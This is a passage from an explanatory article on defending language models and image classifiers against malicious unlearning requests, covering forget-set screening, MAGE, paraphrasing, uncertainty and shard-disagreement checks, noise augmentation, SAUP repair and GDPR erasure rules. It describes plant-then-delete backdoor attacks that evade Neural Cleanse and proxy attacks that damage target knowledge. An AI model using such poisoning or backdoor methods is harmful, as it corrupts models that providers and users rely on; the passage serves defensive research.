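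| Adjusts the current weights | Worked in experiments | Worked in experiments | Worked on image classifiers |

The survey by Ren and colleagues describes several methods that don't change the model's weights, such as adding instructions to the prompt or blocking words that match the forgotten material. These methods also have side effects. For example, a filter that blocks a person's name also blocks answers about anyone else with that name. But the provider can find and delete the rule that caused the problem, which is much easier than finding and undoing a change spread across billions of weights.

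### Checking the text and the requester

A provider that adjusts the weights to unlearn text can first search its training data for the submitted text. If it finds a match, it can unlearn its own stored copy, which would not contain the attacker's added words. This should stop altered requests, but it requires a searchable record of the training data, which is more realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset than for trillions of tokens of web text.

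Without such a record, the provider can test whether the model knows the material. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that this matters even when nobody is attacking. The study used gradient ascent (GA) on a model that had learned certain facts about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. Some requests covered only facts the model had learned, while others added an equal number that it had never seen.

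| Average probability of the correct answer | Before unlearning | Learned facts only | Learned and unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Retain set | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding unseen facts barely improved the forgetting but did much more damage to performance on the retain set. The researchers traced this to the unseen facts' gradients, which overlapped far more with the retain set's gradient. Screening out unfamiliar material would therefore protect the model from honest mistakes as well as some attacks. Screening does not prove where the model's knowledge came from, because a model can learn the same fact from many documents.

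Neither check stops a selected request, because every example in it is genuine. Both also fail against a plant-then-delete attack, because the planted examples were in the training data.

Checking who makes a request restricts the attacker more. The right to erasure covers only a person's own data, so few people could request removal of more than one of the subjects a proxy attacker might choose. In Llama, one proxy did much less damage than sixteen. A copyright holder with a large catalogue could legitimately request many removals, so the check would restrict them less.

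### Requests that carry only a name

A provider can also accept only a name or short description of what to forget, as *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes. Its system, MAGE, then generates the forget set from the model.

MAGE prompts the model about the subject ten times and extracts the people, works and places it mentions. It keeps those that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark, because repeated mentions are more likely to reflect something the model has memorised. It then prompts the model about each of these in connection with the subject and builds a network of associations. It follows paths through the network to pick pairs of linked items, and for each pair it has the model write a question whose answer is the subject. For Taylor Swift, one such question is who released "Blank Space" in 2014. MAGE also generates questions about closely related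 subjects, which the provider can use as a retain set.

The researchers compared MAGE's forget set with the one supplied by the TOFU benchmark, using negative preference optimization (NPO) on Llama-2-7B.

| Score | Before unlearning | TOFU's forget set | MAGE's forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the forgotten answers | 0.995 | 0.036 | 0.073 |
| Overlap with the forgotten answers (ROUGE) | 0.949 | 0.034 | 0.249 |
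| General usefulness | 0.628 | 0.295 | 0.395 |

MAGE removed somewhat less and preserved more of the model's usefulness. The results were different for real celebrities, whom the model knew much better. Unlearning MAGE's forget set with NPO lowered the score on questions about them from 0.68 to 0.33, but also lowered the score on questions about related subjects from 0.69 to 0.40. A forget set written by the provider can evidently still do considerable damage to the model's knowledge of subjects outside the request.

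Generating the forget set took roughly 140 queries for each fictitious author and 880 for each celebrity. The process can also miss facts. For one TOFU author, MAGE recovered the birthplace, genre and awards, but not the gender or parents' occupations.

This approach should prevent an attacker from adding words to the forget set or choosing individual training examples. The paper's main experiments measure forgetting and general performance, not how well the approach resists an attack. The approach doesn't protect against the proxy attack, which already works by submitting names.

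Honest requesters may benefit too. When Kim and colleagues asked a model to forget only some of the facts it knew about an author, it forgot the omitted facts no more than it forgot the retain set. People can't see everything a model has learned about them, so a forget set they write themselves is likely to miss some of it.

### Rewriting the submitted text

A less drastic option is to paraphrase the requester's text before unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning still works on paraphrased text. They had a language model rewrite biology texts from the WMDP forget set, keeping the meaning, and then applied representation misdirection (RMU) to Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 63.9% to 31.4%, compared with 32.3% with the original texts. The two unlearned models had almost the same general knowledge.

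Rewriting reduced retained knowledge more in the experiment on the Harry Potter books, which used NPO. Unlearning either version of the text removed nearly all verbatim recall, but the score for knowledge of the retain set was 50.7 with the rewritten text and 57.2 with the original.

Rewriting probably works because it preserves the important words. Wang and colleagues had a language model mark the words in the WMDP texts that mattered most for unlearning, and 94.5% of them remained after rewriting. Using only the marked words worked about as well as using the full texts.

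Rewriting should disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens, but it would do little against an attacker who relies on the choice of subject, because it preserves the subject matter and many of the ordinary words. Wang and colleagues' results show that rewriting is compatible with unlearning, but they studied natural changes to the text and did not test whether rewriting stops deliberate poisoning.

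### Detecting suspicious removals

Researchers have tested ways to detect malicious unlearning requests on image classifiers. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* proposes two checks for plant-then-delete attacks that a provider can run before unlearning anything. Both rely on the masking images being harder to learn because they conflict with the poison images.

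One check measures how uncertain the classifier is about an image that someone wants removed, using

$$1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the probability it gives to class $c$. If it gives one class 98% and another 2%, the score is 0.04. If it splits them 60% to 40%, the score is 0.48. The provider would treat high scores as suspicious.

The other check is for providers who use SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data. The provider looks for images on which the models disagree, because a typical clean image should get similar answers from all of them, while a masking image should get a confident correct answer mainly from the model that trained on it.

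The researchers used AUC to measure how well each check separated masking images from clean ones. Random guessing scores 0.5. For the white-square backdoor on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty check scored 0.92 with a single model and 0.79 with five shards, and the disagreement check scored 0.82 with five shards and 0.76 with nine. Scores fall with more shards because each shard model trains on fewer images, so it can fit the masking images more closely and its answers on clean images become less consistent.

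These checks come at a useful time, because a scan before the deletions is unlikely to find a backdoor that is still masked. Neural Cleanse, a standard backdoor detector, gave the masked models an average anomaly score of 1.06, well below its alarm threshold of 2.

Neither check would work easily against the other attacks on language models. The examples in a selected request need not conflict with anything in the training data, so the model is not especially likely to be uncertain about them. Many honest requests would also look suspicious, since people may ask to remove obscure personal details that the model has learned poorly.

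### Adding noise during unlearning

Dang and colleagues propose random noise augmentation, a change to the retain loss, to keep ordinary forget-set words from disrupting the model's answers. The provider runs retain-set text through the original model, adds a small random vector to the activations at one layer, and trains the unlearned model to match the result. The noise makes the model less sensitive to small shifts in its activations, including those that forget-set words cause.

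They also estimated the probability that a forget-set word no longer increases the loss on an ordinary question:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_n} \cdot \frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the typical size of the shift that the word causes, $\sigma_n$ is the size of the added noise, and $\rho$ measures how much more sensitive the loss is when the word is present. If $\sigma_w = \sigma_n$ and $\rho = 1$, the probability is about 0.35. Doubling the noise raises it to 0.42, but no amount of noise can raise it above 0.5. In the experiments, adding more noise eventually reduced accuracy.

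Adding noise recovered much of the accuracy lost on multiple-choice questions containing a forget-set term, but the amount varied by method. The average recovery was 66% of the lost accuracy for representation methods such as RMU and 52% for preference-based methods, with little change in forgetting or general knowledge. Recovery was only 34% for RMU itself, and for NPO it was 61% with one retain loss and 19% with another.

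These triggers arose by accident in non-malicious unlearning runs. The method might also weaken an attack that makes common words disrupt the model, but an attacker who deliberately repeats those words could cause larger shifts than those Dang and colleagues studied.

### Repairing the damage after unlearning

Li and colleagues designed Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP) to defend against their own proxy attack. With SAUP, the provider accepts the unlearning request without trying to infer why someone made it.

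Before unlearning, the provider compares the requested subjects with a list of protected subjects, using the same overlap measure and threshold that the attacker uses to choose proxies. It flags every protected subject that overlaps with a requested one and records the layers where they overlap.

The provider then unlearns the requested subjects with its usual method. Afterwards, it trains the model further to restore the flagged subjects, by minimising

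$$\lambda_V L_V + \lambda_R L_R - \lambda_U L_U + \lambda_{\text{dec}} L_{\text{dec}}$$

The $\lambda$ values weight the terms. Lowering $L_V$ restores correct answers about the flagged subjects, and lowering $L_R$ preserves answers about unrelated ones. Because $L_U$ is subtracted, training keeps raising the loss on the requested subjects. The decoupling term $L_{\text{dec}}$ pushes the activations of each requested subject away from those of the protected subject it overlaps with.

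These aims can still conflict, because a step that restores a protected subject may also revive a requested one. Let $g_V$ and $g_U$ be the gradients of $L_V$ and $L_U$. When they point in broadly the same direction, SAUP replaces $g_V$ with

$$g_V - \frac{g_V \cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U \rVert^2}\, g_U$$

This removes the part of the recovery step that would also restore the requested subjects. For example, if $g_V = (2, 1)$ and $g_U = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 1)$, and a small step in that direction leaves $L_U$ unchanged to first order. The more closely the gradients align, the shorter the remaining step. At a cosine of 0.9, the step keeps 44% of its original length.

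The table shows factual-correctness scores for Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Subjects and method | Targets, original | Targets, after attack | Targets, after SAUP | Requested, original | Requested, after unlearning | Requested, after SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, GA | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
| General facts, NPO | 0.842 | 0.485 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.294 | 0.585 |
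| Medical terms, GA | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.655 |
| Medical terms, NPO | 0.830 | 0.442 | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.463 | 0.620 |
| Demographic groups, GA | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.382 | 0.460 |
| Demographic groups, NPO | 0.850 | 0.314 | 0.751 | 0.787 | 0.367 | 0.460 |

On average, SAUP restored about 85% of what the targets had lost, but it also brought back some of the material the provider had agreed to remove. For general facts, the requested subjects' scores rose by 0.213 under GA and 0.291 under NPO, which reversed about half of the forgetting. For demographic groups, SAUP reversed about a fifth. In Qwen, it restored about two-thirds of the targets' loss, and the requested subjects' scores changed by between −0.051 and +0.075.

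Li and colleagues also tested a simpler repair, which skips the decoupling and projection steps and retrains the model only on protected subjects whose answers got worse after unlearning. After NPO on medical terms, it restored the targets' score to 0.805, slightly higher than the 0.785 with SAUP, but the score on the subjects requested for unlearning also rose to 0.702, compared with 0.620 with SAUP.

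The tests gave SAUP's detection step an advantage. The protected list included every subject in the dataset the targets came from, and the researchers had chosen the targets using the same overlap measure and threshold that SAUP uses to flag them, so SAUP was certain to flag every target. The results show how well the repair works once the provider knows what to repair, but not how often the provider would miss a damaged subject.

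It is also unclear how much general knowledge the repair restores. After SAUP, Llama assigned a typical probability of about 96% per token to its original answers about demographic groups, so it may have memorised their wording. But in a few examples it also gave sensible answers to other kinds of question, such as what "women" would mean in a census.

### Refusing a request and the right to erasure

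The law leaves a provider some room to refuse a request. The EDPB notes that the right to erasure applies only on six grounds. The right also has five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. None of them mentions damage to a model. Article 12 of the GDPR also allows an organisation to refuse a request if it can demonstrate that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

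An automated warning would be weak evidence that a request is malicious. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are malicious, and a check flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 80 attackers and 9,990 honest people, so refusing every flagged request would deny thousands of people a legal right in order to stop 80 attacks. The EDPB lists misuse of the exceptions to that right as a recurring problem, and recommends involving legal or compliance staff in refusals.

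A provider could use such a warning to decide how to carry out a request instead of whether to accept it. The provider could delete its stored copy of the data, leave that data out of the next training run, and filter the current model's answers in the meantime. The requester would then have no influence over the current weights.

A filter is less certain to satisfy the law. Ren and colleagues classify filtering as suppression, which leaves the knowledge in the model, and suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. The EDPB also reports that some organisations use ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion, which raises a similar concern about data that remains recoverable.

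SAUP's repair could also restore part of what an honest requester asked the provider to remove, if the requester's name happens to overlap with a protected subject. The provider would therefore need to test the requested subjects again after the repair. If too much had returned, removing it again could damage the protected subjects a second time.
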